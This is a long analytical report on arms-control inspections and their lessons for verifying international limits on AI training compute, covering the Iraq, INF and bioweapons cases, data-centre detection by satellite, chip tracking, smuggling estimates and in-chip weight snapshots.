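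If A's conflict value instead rises by 2(τ − 0.3), no level of access works. Each extra visit makes cheating easier to detect, but it also reduces the reward that B would lose by cheating. The left side peaks at 0.61, when τ is 0.4, which is below the required 0.71.

That result depends on B's conflict value staying at 3. If B loses whatever A gains, B has more to fear from a conflict that begins while inspectors are in the country, which helps to deter B. A deal then works for τ between about 0.46 and 0.66. Above that range the second condition fails, because A has learned so much that no division of the 10 satisfies both sides. With a still steeper gain of 4(τ − 0.3), A needs τ of at least 0.62, but B can't safely allow more than 0.48, so there is no deal.

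Coe and Vaynman prove that if visits reveal nothing useful in a conflict, some level of access always supports a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. It therefore matters a great deal how steeply A's gain rises with access. That depends partly on the weapon, since small weapons that factories make quickly require more intrusive searches, and partly on what else is at the site. Regular checks at Iran's enrichment plants under the 2015 nuclear deal revealed little about its other forces, but checks at its military bases could have given the United States a list of targets.

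Coe and Vaynman show that without a deal, B keeps inspectors out even when both sides know it is arming, simply because visits would weaken it in a conflict. An innocent state has the same reason to refuse, so a refusal is poor evidence of cheating.

### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

American officials repeatedly treated Iraq's refusals to give inspectors access as evidence of hidden weapons. After the 1991 war, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched the country for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, which nobody could have done from outside. Iraq concealed most of its biological programme for years, and the details emerged only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

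Meanwhile the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, describe how the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Saddam's palaces were large enough to hide serious weapons work, so inspectors had to see them, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing Iraq's weapons programmes and protecting Saddam, so inspectors could hardly question its staff about weapons without also learning about his security.

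Iraq's behaviour fits this explanation well. Almost all the visits it obstructed were to sites of this kind. In captured recordings of their meetings, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Some American analysts suggested at the time that Iraq might be protecting the regime as well as weapons, but their superiors mostly disregarded this. By 2002 the belief that Iraq still had weapons programmes rested almost entirely on presumption. Iraq was known to be good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence did not seem reassuring.

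Regime security is only part of the explanation, because Iraq did have weapons programmes to hide until the mid-1990s. It had suspended them by 1996, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

Coe and Vaynman also say that without the trade-off, the United States could have satisfied itself about Iraq's weapons and the 2003 war would not have happened. This is doubtful. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and entered sites, including palaces, with little obstruction, and the United States invaded four months later. Iraq had let them in only under threat of invasion, so the United States had reason to doubt that the access would last. But removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the United States might have gone to war whatever the inspectors reported.

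### Britain's bare cupboard

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Spies could not have checked such limits, because a country with conscription could quickly expand its army from trained civilians, and a factory that made airliners could switch to making bombers.

Inspectors could have checked compliance with arms limits between the world wars. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament under the Treaty of Versailles, and both Britain and France thought the supervision had worked. France insisted on inspections in any general agreement on land or air forces.

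Britain refused to accept inspectors. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that they might discover how far its stocks of war material had fallen, in some cases to a "dangerously low level". It considered such low stocks acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them. The United States similarly worried that Japanese inspectors would see how weak its defences in the Philippines were.

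The British case differs from the model in one respect, because Britain worried about what its partner France would learn as well as what its enemies would. Under the Locarno Treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to help France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show that the promise was worthless. An inspection can therefore be dangerous even if the visiting state has no wish to exploit what it learns.

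Coe and Vaynman suggest that the powers could have avoided inspections by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, because spies would then not have needed to distinguish military lorries from others. But the ban would have left the powers without motor transport.

It is hard to say how much the British refusal mattered, because Germany's withdrawal from the Geneva disarmament conference in October 1933 would probably have ended the talks anyway.

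Narrower inspection rules would not have helped Britain much, because inspectors would have had to count the stocks whose size it wanted to hide. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article by Vaynman, gives another example of a secret that no rule can protect. To prove that a weapon is absent from its bases, a state has to say where the bases are, and a rival can use that information to choose targets in a war. Where a state can prove compliance without revealing the secret, negotiators can limit what inspectors see, provided the host can confirm that the limits work. Confirming this was also the difficulty with information barriers for warheads.

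### From "anytime, anywhere" to a factory gate

The INF Treaty talks come closer to an experiment than the other cases, because the countries and the missiles stayed the same while the proposed inspections changed. The missiles were small and mobile, so satellites could not track them. In the first round, between 1980 and 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", at almost any site connected with missiles. The Soviet Union refused, believing the Americans would use the visits to study the strengths and weaknesses of its weapons.

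The American offer may not have been entirely serious. According to Coe and Vaynman, the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would have considered unsafe for itself, because it expected the Soviet Union to refuse and be blamed.

As a treaty became more likely, officials in Washington worried that Soviet inspectors in the United States would see stealth technology, advanced radar and industrial processes. Some nicknamed the inspection proposal "Fruit Loops", because inspectors could in principle have demanded to see the Kellogg's factory that made the cereal. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether.

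In late 1983, the Pentagon asked Sandia National Laboratories to find ways of monitoring the exits of a missile factory. By 1986 the laboratory was working on specific designs, and it built a full-scale site to test them. This work led to the X-ray checks at the Votkinsk gate. American officials knew that the Soviet Union could hide some violations under the narrower rules, but they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

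Soviet leaders were changing their minds at about the same time. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections of conventional forces in Europe. Sergei Akhromeev, the head of the General Staff, objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganised some Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The political members overruled him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that the resistance to inspections had mostly been meant to hide weaknesses. Akhromeev's objection resembled the British Admiralty's, but Mikhail Gorbachev's government decided that embarrassing the army would do little harm to Soviet security.

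By 1987 the positions had partly reversed. The Soviet Union offered to let inspectors inside the factories that made the missiles, while the United States asked only to post inspectors at the gates. Less than a month before the INF Treaty was signed, the most contentious issues included American sites that Washington wanted to exempt from inspection.

This is good evidence for the trade-off, because a government that cared only about catching cheats would have taken the Soviet offer. The Soviet Union does not seem to have objected to inspectors on principle either, since it accepted them in Antarctica in 1959, where they could learn nothing important about its armed forces.

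The comparison between the two rounds is imperfect, though, because Gorbachev came to power between them. In her later book, Vaynman gives such political changes a central role. A government that is sure its rival will cheat sees no point in an agreement. Political upheaval in the rival state makes the government less sure, so a deal becomes worth trying, but only with strong monitoring in case the old suspicion was right. When Ronald Reagan met his advisers on 10 September 1987 to discuss the unresolved issues in the INF Treaty, verification topped the list, and they argued about whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate.

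In the earlier model, the trade-off limits which inspections two rivals can tolerate. Vaynman's argument adds that political change helps explain when they look for such inspections.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

Sandia's engineers could design a narrow check because a banned missile had different dimensions from a permitted one. Few weapons can be distinguished so easily. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work Daley discusses, compare technologies on two variables. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and looking closely exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used.

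A missile in a silo is easy to recognise and stands apart from the rest of the economy. Nuclear material is harder to verify, because the same enrichment plant can make fuel for a reactor or material for a bomb. But there are few nuclear plants, and an inspector who visits one learns little about the country's army or its other industries.

In biotechnology, the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent, so its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Inspectors may also see valuable processes in the same building that have nothing to do with weapons.

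The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a problem for Coe and Vaynman's model. It bans weapons that satellites can't detect and provides for no inspectors, so under the model states would not have agreed to it. The United States probably agreed because it saw little to lose. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, and his government thought they added little to its nuclear forces. It seems to have assumed, wrongly, that the Soviet Union would not be strongly tempted to build them either.

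The United States opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after the discovery of the Soviet programme. It did so mainly to protect its own research on defence against biological weapons, according to a history of the programme by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas that Coe and Vaynman quote. The United States thereby gave up a chance to inspect the equivalent Russian laboratories.

Negotiators worked on an inspection protocol to the convention from 1995 until July 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The American delegation said the protocol would put defence and business secrets at risk and would not help verify compliance. If both claims were right, the protocol was like the example where no level of access works, because the visits in the draft would have revealed some secrets without catching a cheat, and visits intrusive enough to catch one would have revealed too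 much.

Daley points out that, besides the trade-off, the talks suffered from disputes over export controls, which had little to do with what inspectors might see.

The Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a technology's integration into the civilian economy matters less than whether inspectors can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones. The chemical industry is at least as widespread as biotechnology and has just as many trade secrets, yet most governments accept inspections of it. One reason is probably that a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of known ingredients, which a treaty can list and an inspector can test for. A biological weapons programme can start from a small culture and grow what it needs, so inspectors have much less to measure.

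### How much checking is enough?

A different explanation is that the main difficulty lies within each government. According to Daley, the political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues that instruments can't determine what counts as adequate verification. Scientists can say how small a violation a system would catch and how often it would raise false alarms. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and opponents can treat any gap in verification as a reason to reject the treaty. The dispute over test-ban inspections in 1963 followed this pattern.

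Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes are hard to settle only because of the trade-off. If inspections revealed no other secrets, the two governments could settle the dispute by adopting whatever level of checking the most demanding politician on either side wanted.

This reply works for sceptics who want better checks, but not for people who oppose the agreement itself, because they can raise their demands each time the other side meets them. Coe and Vaynman's own material includes a case that fits Gallagher's argument at least as well as theirs. In 1984, the Office of the Secretary of Defense wanted the American draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention to require "unimpeded" access to all military and government sites. The State Department, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies objected that the United States should not propose a rule it couldn't accept itself. These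 officials served the same country and faced the same rival, so the military facts alone can't explain their disagreement.

The INF talks are better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because the United States demanded less access once the Soviet Union began to agree to its demands. Domestic opponents who only wanted to block the treaty would have kept asking for more. The two explanations also reinforce each other, because fear of espionage limits access, which leaves some doubt about compliance, and opponents can use that doubt to demand more access.

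### Cost, and weapons that need no visits

The cost of inspections also explains little of states' reluctance to admit inspectors. The IAEA's yearly safeguards budget is less than 0.01 per cent of the $2.7 trillion that the world spent on its armed forces in 2016. Coe and Vaynman leave monitoring costs out of their model for this reason, though they accept that a high enough cost could prevent a deal. Cost matters more when states choose between types of inspection, as it did when New START dropped portal monitoring.

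A better explanation is that many agreements don't need inspectors. The parties to agreements such as SALT I and the naval treaties never had to decide whether to accept visits. But negotiators often chose what to limit because satellites could observe it, so the trade-off may have influenced these agreements too. A 1964 proposal would have frozen the numbers of missiles themselves, but it failed because neither side was really willing to admit the inspectors it required.

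Trust can also make inspectors unnecessary. Vaynman argues that states which expect each other to cooperate may not need a formal agreement. If political change makes them less confident, they may sign one with light monitoring, such as an exchange of reports, as a hedge. Some of the agreements without inspectors in the Uppsala database are probably of this kind, and counting them as refusals would be a mistake.

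### Does strict verification put states off ratifying?

Fear of inspectors does not appear to be a large obstacle once states have signed an agreement. If it were, agreements with strict verification should have more signatories that never ratify, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues found a weak and statistically insignificant correlation in the opposite direction in the Uppsala data. Neither dispute procedures nor the number of parties made a significant difference. The Arms Trade Treaty, which provides for reports from its members but has no inspectors, had one of the largest gaps between signature and ratification in the database, with about a quarter of its signatories yet to ratify.

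The team suggests that domestic politics matters more than treaty design. In the United States, for example, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and a change of government can undo years of work. This explanation is plausible, but the team bases it on earlier research and individual cases. The team's own data show only that the design features it tested don't explain the gap.

The team measured strictness by counting verification mechanisms, which, like the intensity score, favours long inspection protocols. The data also list a ratification gap of 100 per cent for the 2015 deal with Iran, although its negotiators deliberately made it a political agreement that needed no ratification. The deal had some of the most demanding verification in the database, so this case alone could noticeably affect a weak correlation.

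More importantly, ratification data can't show refusals that came before any treaty was signed, such as Britain's between the wars or the Soviet Union's in the first round of the INF talks.

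## What can be learned about AI computing without entering a data centre?

Outsiders can find very large data centres and estimate their computing capacity fairly well, but they can't see what the computers are doing. Even if a state refuses inspectors, outsiders can therefore learn a lot about its AI industry, though not whether it is keeping to limits on the models it trains.

### Why compute is the usual target

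Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on compute, because the other ingredients of AI are too easy to copy. A finished model is a file, and a better training method can spread in a conversation. Chips are physical objects, and a big training run needs thousands of them. Daley calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can leave evidence before the model is complete.

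The chips also depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

### How much power a large training run needs

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations. That is about ten times the size of the largest runs in 2024, according to Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*. If *N* chips each complete *r* useful operations a second, a run of *C* operations takes

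$$t = \frac{C}{N r}$$

Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement, performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 100,000 chips complete a training run of about 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. Each chip draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, so the site needs about 140 MW. With 10,000 chips, the site needs about 14 MW and the run takes about 290 days.

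Newer chips need less power for the same work. Under the method the research organisation Epoch AI uses to track data centres, described in its *Methodology*, an Nvidia B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s and draws about 2.5 kW including overheads. About 40,000 B200s could finish the run in 29 days on 100 MW, and 10,000 would take 116 days on 25 MW.

The table extends the comparison to two real sites, using estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Google Omaha*. It assumes that every chip achieves the same share of its theoretical speed and that cooling and other overheads add 20 per cent to the power each site needs for computing equipment.

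| Hardware | Power per H100-equivalent | Power to finish 10²⁶ operations in 29 days | Time needed at a 10 MW site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.4 kW | 140 MW | 405 days |
| Nvidia B200 | 1.0 kW | 100 MW | 290 days |
| Huawei chips at Horinger, China | 2.5 kW | 250 MW | 730 days |
| Google chips at Omaha, as projected for 2028 | 0.5 kW | 52 MW | 150 days |

A site of 100 MW or more would stand out in satellite images, but one of 10 or 15 MW is near the limit of what analysts can recognise. An agreement would set its limit in computing operations rather than megawatts, and the amount of computing each megawatt supports keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten. These rates imply that computing per megawatt at the largest sites doubles about every 23 months,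 so a site just too small to notice can do more computing each year.

### Satellite and thermal images

Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Satellite images are especially useful for following construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines two cases, including the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Its builder announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that the foundations were not yet fully laid, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August.

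The other case is xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines. Photographs from an aircraft in spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Because turbines stand outdoors, observers could compare a declared limit with a count from above, much as in arms-control verification.

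The Federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch or monitoring finished ones, because little changes outside a working data centre. Spinning fans sometimes give analysts a clue, as they leave coloured fringes in images from satellites that record different colours at slightly different moments. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* used such fringes in an August 2026 image, along with the finished structure, to conclude that one of the Horinger buildings was operating.

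Thermal images are a more direct sign of activity. SatVu, which sells the images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its satellites, with a resolution of 3.5 metres, can show a site starting up days or weeks before its owner announces it. The company also plans to use the method on steel and cement works and other heavy industry, according to DataCentreNews UK. Heat shows that equipment is running but not what it is for, so a thermal image alone can't show whether a site is running AI chips or mining cryptocurrency.

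Small sites are much harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten compare three sizes. A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment that is unusual on such a small building. A facility with 1,000 can use the kind of chillers found on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

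### How Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity

Epoch AI has the most detailed public system for tracking AI data centres. Its analysts usually start with text rather than images. For example, after The New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, they searched satellite images of Madison County and found large buildings on freshly cleared land. They confirmed that the site was Amazon's by comparing the buildings with those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

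The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment:

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

A data centre's cooling must remove the heat from its computing equipment, whose power draw is called IT power, plus an overhead for heat from other sources, such as lighting. At one building of Google's Omaha site, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 MW.

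Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure, so an estimate of 140 MW means roughly 100 to 196 MW. Misidentifying equipment can cause a much larger error. The analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which they recognised as unrealistic for the building.

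Epoch AI estimates computing capacity by dividing a data centre's power by the power each chip needs, including overheads. It often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time, which adds more uncertainty. For Horinger, it estimates 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

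On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The figures in Koopmanschap and Barten's July paper put the coverage at only 15 per cent. The rise suggests that much of the missing capacity could be found by looking for it. The interval is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly. Epoch AI also wasn't searching for sites that a government was trying to hide.

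### Electricity

A run of 10²⁶ operations on H100s uses about 97 gigawatt-hours, whether 100,000 chips do it in a month or 10,000 chips in ten months. Anyone with a year of a building's electricity records could therefore estimate the most computing it could have done. Wasil and colleagues compare this to how economists have used electricity consumption to check China's reported growth.

Electricity records are hard to get, because another country's utilities would have to cooperate or an intelligence service would have to steal the data. Even with the records, a steady load of 10 MW would not be enough to identify an AI data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, probably an undercount, that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above that size in 2023. Cryptocurrency mines and factories that run day and night also draw steady power.

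Grid records also miss data centres that avoid the grid, but those need their own power plants. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts four such projects in the United States, built over 18 months, with a combined capacity of 2 GW. Their turbines were easy to see. Satellite images that Cleanview commissioned showed nearly 60 at xAI's two sites.

### Following the chips

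Production and sales figures can show how many chips exist and who bought them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

When sales figures are missing, analysts can estimate a chipmaker's output from its supply of a scarce component. Epoch AI, for example, estimates Huawei's output from its supply of high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as it could get from domestic suppliers in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

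Customs records can show where chips went, but smugglers try to make them misleading. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Known allegations, most of them not proven in court, cover almost 300,000. Epoch AI allows for false allegations and assumes that investigators have detected about a quarter of the smuggling. It bases that assumption partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and says the true rate could be as low as 10 per cent. A second estimate, based on the number of Chinese dealers and how much they sell, is similar.

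According to customs data, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 resembles the "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting. Import records alone would not have revealed it, because someone had to count the equipment at the data centres. The gap doesn't prove that the chips went to China.

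There is no sign that one organisation has all 660,000 H100-equivalents in one place, which would let it complete 10²⁶ operations in about four and a half days. Much of the reported trade consists of small orders from many sellers, and the buyers could be running hundreds of unrelated systems.

### Filings and money

Companies and local governments publish a lot about data centres. American operators, for example, usually need an air-quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the permit can give the number and size of the generators. Permits also show what a company intends to build, which satellite images cannot. But plans can change after a permit is filed, and many countries publish much less.

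Bloomberg found Chinese planning documents for 39 data centres with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. People familiar with American investigations doubted that any smuggling network could supply so many. The Decoder reports that Bloomberg found no direct evidence of anyone buying the chips centrally. The documents showed only what was planned, so an analyst who counted the chips as real might have been badly wrong.

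Financial records might reveal a project before construction starts. A 140 MW data centre costs about $4.2 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a typical cost of $30 billion per gigawatt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching purchases of chips and other components, and tracking the hundreds to thousands of people with the skills to contribute to frontier AI or chip-making. But a government can disguise a purchase more easily than a private smuggler, since it controls its own banks and budget.

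### Insiders and intercepted messages

Whistleblowers and intelligence services are the only outside sources that could directly reveal what a data centre is used for. An engineer may know which model the company is training, and an intercepted message may mention it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six main layers of verification, and treats satellite images as a less robust supplement.

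That ranking fits the record of arms control, where defectors and informants exposed programmes that satellites could not identify. But neither whistleblowers nor intelligence is dependable. Baker and colleagues say the value of whistleblowers depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Intelligence is also hard for other countries to check, because the state that collected it usually won't reveal how it did so.

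Rewards can encourage people to report wrongdoing. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme that pays whistleblowers on financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. Three people shared $83 million after reporting Merrill Lynch's misuse of customers' money. An engineer on a secret government project would face far greater risks, and might have no safe way to contact a foreign inspectorate or collect a reward.

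### Could a state hide a large data centre?

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably locate sites down to about 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that sites with 10,000 are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them. But if a state is actively concealing its data centres, they think outsiders can't rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000.

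The evidence for the lower figure is thin. It comes from a single study in which a computer program classified satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed the four below that size. Other data centres above 10 MW may be harder to recognise. Epoch AI notes that a standard Amazon data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips, which probably puts it above 10 MW. However, intelligence services may be able to detect more than the study suggests, because they have sources that no public study can test.

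Koopmanschap and Barten also use production figures to set an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. They expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million chips without a known corporate owner, which would leave a limit of about a million. That is still very high, and it assumes that the traced chips are where their owners say they are, when a government could direct a known company to move some of them.

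Supporters of an agreement are more optimistic. According to a proposal for a US–China deal, summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep up. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Even if only 1 per cent of that is outside these data centres, it could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 13 days.

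Whether 1 per cent matters depends on the purpose of the agreement. The parties can probably tolerate it if they want to stop a rival from secretly overtaking much larger declared projects, but they can't if they want to prevent anyone from building a model above a fixed size. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

### Capacity is not use

Outside observation can estimate a data centre's capacity, but even exact figures for every data centre would not show what the computers are used for, which is the main question. With 81,000 H100-equivalents, Horinger could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days, or ten such runs a year. It could instead be used all year to answer customers' questions, and the building, the fans and the electricity bill could look much the same.

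Epoch AI's *Data centers* notes that companies may use the same sites to experiment with models, train them and run them for customers. Its analysts often don't know which company is using a site. For example, they list Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but mark this as speculative. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates China's total from outside, argues that the American government can't know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

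Telling a permitted model from a forbidden one is harder still. Of two training runs of the same size, one could produce a weather model and the other a model that is good at cyberattacks. Satellite images similarly showed how many missile silos a country had, but not the warheads inside. Negotiators could limit the silos themselves because silos had no other use, but a limit on data centres would also restrict ordinary business.

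### Why compute becomes a weaker guide

A limit on training operations is useful only while it takes roughly that many operations to build a dangerous model, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. If that number halved every year (an invented rate), a model that once took 10²⁶ operations would take an eighth as many after three years, and 10,000 H100s could train it in 36 days instead of 290.

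The parties could lower the limit to keep up, but they would then have to find much smaller sites. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Reaching the upper limit would take 100,000 H100s 290 days, and reaching it in a month would require 1.4 GW. Reaching the lower limit would take 1,000 H100s 29 days, drawing 1.4 MW in a building with the same cooling equipment as a supermarket. Outside observation could therefore help a great deal with the upper limit but very little with the lower one.

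A developer can also spread one training run over several sites. Chips used to need constant fast connections to train a model together, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately and exchange updates less often. In his newsletter Import AI (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expects such training to become common and to cause "various inconveniences" for policies that try to control the technology.

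Spreading the work across more sites doesn't necessarily hide it, because each extra site is another chance of discovery. If a state divides a run among ten sites and outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance that they find none is about 0.1 per cent. If the sites are so small that each has only a 10 per cent chance of being found, the chance of finding none rises to about 35 per cent. These figures assume that finding one site doesn't help to find the others. Where the sites are known but belong to different companies or countries, Daley sees an accounting problem, because someone has to establish that the separate computations belong to one model.

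Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain new abilities by computing for longer when they answer, with no new training run to detect. Further training of an existing model can also take little computation. The draft treaty would ban such training above 10²³ operations, which 1,000 H100s could complete in three days. Only an insider, intercepted communications or records from the chips would be likely to reveal a run of that size.

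## What would inspectors and built-in instruments check inside a data centre?

Inspectors and instruments would check that a data centre holds the chips its owner declared, and that those chips did the work the owner says they did. Counting chips needs little new technology. Checking the work is much harder, because the verifier has to examine secret models and data without getting a copy. Most of the instruments for this exist only as designs.

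### A declared training run

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁶ operations. State B declares a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It says that last month it used them for 23 days on one training run of 8×10²⁵ operations, then for the remaining week to answer customers' questions. If B had instead trained the model for all 30 days, the run would have slightly exceeded the limit. B might also have moved some chips elsewhere or trained the model on forbidden data.

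State A's inspectors would learn little about how the chips are being used from walking through the building, because a rack used to train a model looks much like one used to answer questions. Wasil and colleagues think inspectors could establish a data centre's size and check its hardware, but would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect forbidden training.

### Counting the chips

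Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from B's list and ask to see those chips. If B had moved 5,000 of the 100,000 listed chips to a secret site, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including a missing one. To find chips that B left off the list, inspectors would have to pick racks at random and check that their chips are on the list. Neither check would find racks behind a false wall. The IAEA guards against hidden rooms by checking a nuclear plant's design during construction, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres.

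After the count, inspectors could seal the servers and leave cameras, as they do in nuclear stores. But servers need far more attention than cans of plutonium. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses data from Meta to estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 hours of chip use. At that rate, B's data centre would have about 48 failures a day. Even if technicians had to open a server for only some of these, inspectors would need a quick way to record repairs and replace seals.

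### Snapshots of a model in training

A model consists of billions of numbers, called *weights*, which training gradually adjusts. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds part of it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using these weights as a record of what each chip was doing.

The chip's built-in software would pause the chip at random moments, about once every ten days, and copy the chip's share of the weights to B's own storage. It would also compute a *hash*, a short code that in practice only those exact weights produce, and keep it for inspectors. The hash doesn't reveal the weights, but it stops B from substituting different ones later. The random timing stops B from swapping in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

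The number of chips that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period is

$$s \ge \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left(1-\frac{H}{aTC}\,(1-e^{-fT_m})\right)}\cdot\frac{T_m}{T}$$

Here *p* is the desired chance of catching a forbidden run, *H* is the limit, in operations, *a* is the number of operations one chip completes in a day, and *C* is the number of chips. The run lasts *T* days, the monitoring period lasts $T_m$ days, and each chip takes *f* snapshots a day. The fraction *H*/(*aTC*) is the share of the chips that the run must occupy, and the expression in brackets is the chance that a given chip took at least one snapshot during the period.

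If B spread a forbidden run over a year, it would occupy about 8 per cent of the chips, and inspectors would have a 90 per cent chance of catching it by examining about 30 chips a year. The formula assumes a run of at least twice the limit, because snapshots from the first half don't prove a violation.

B's declaration makes smaller violations easier to catch. B says that training stopped after 23 days, so snapshots from the last week should contain the finished model. Each chip has about a 50 per cent chance of having taken a snapshot that week, so ten chips chosen at random would almost certainly include one that did. If the weights in that snapshot don't match the finished model, B has to explain what else the chip was running.

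Shavit estimated that catching runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. He assumed a world stock equal to 30 million H100s, and the total at the end of 2025 was about 22 million, so his estimate is still reasonable. However, the 232 inspectors include only the people who examine chips.

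The guarantee covers only monitored chips, and many older chips lack the necessary security features. The built-in software also cannot easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

### Repeating part of the run

A snapshot is useful only if B can show how the weights came about. Shavit would therefore require B to keep a *training transcript*, containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints. The verifier picks a checkpoint $W_i$ at random, repeats the next *k* steps of training, and compares the result $W'_{i+k}$ with B's next checkpoint:

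$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \varepsilon$$

The tolerance ε is necessary because chips introduce tiny rounding differences, so even two honest repetitions slowly drift apart.

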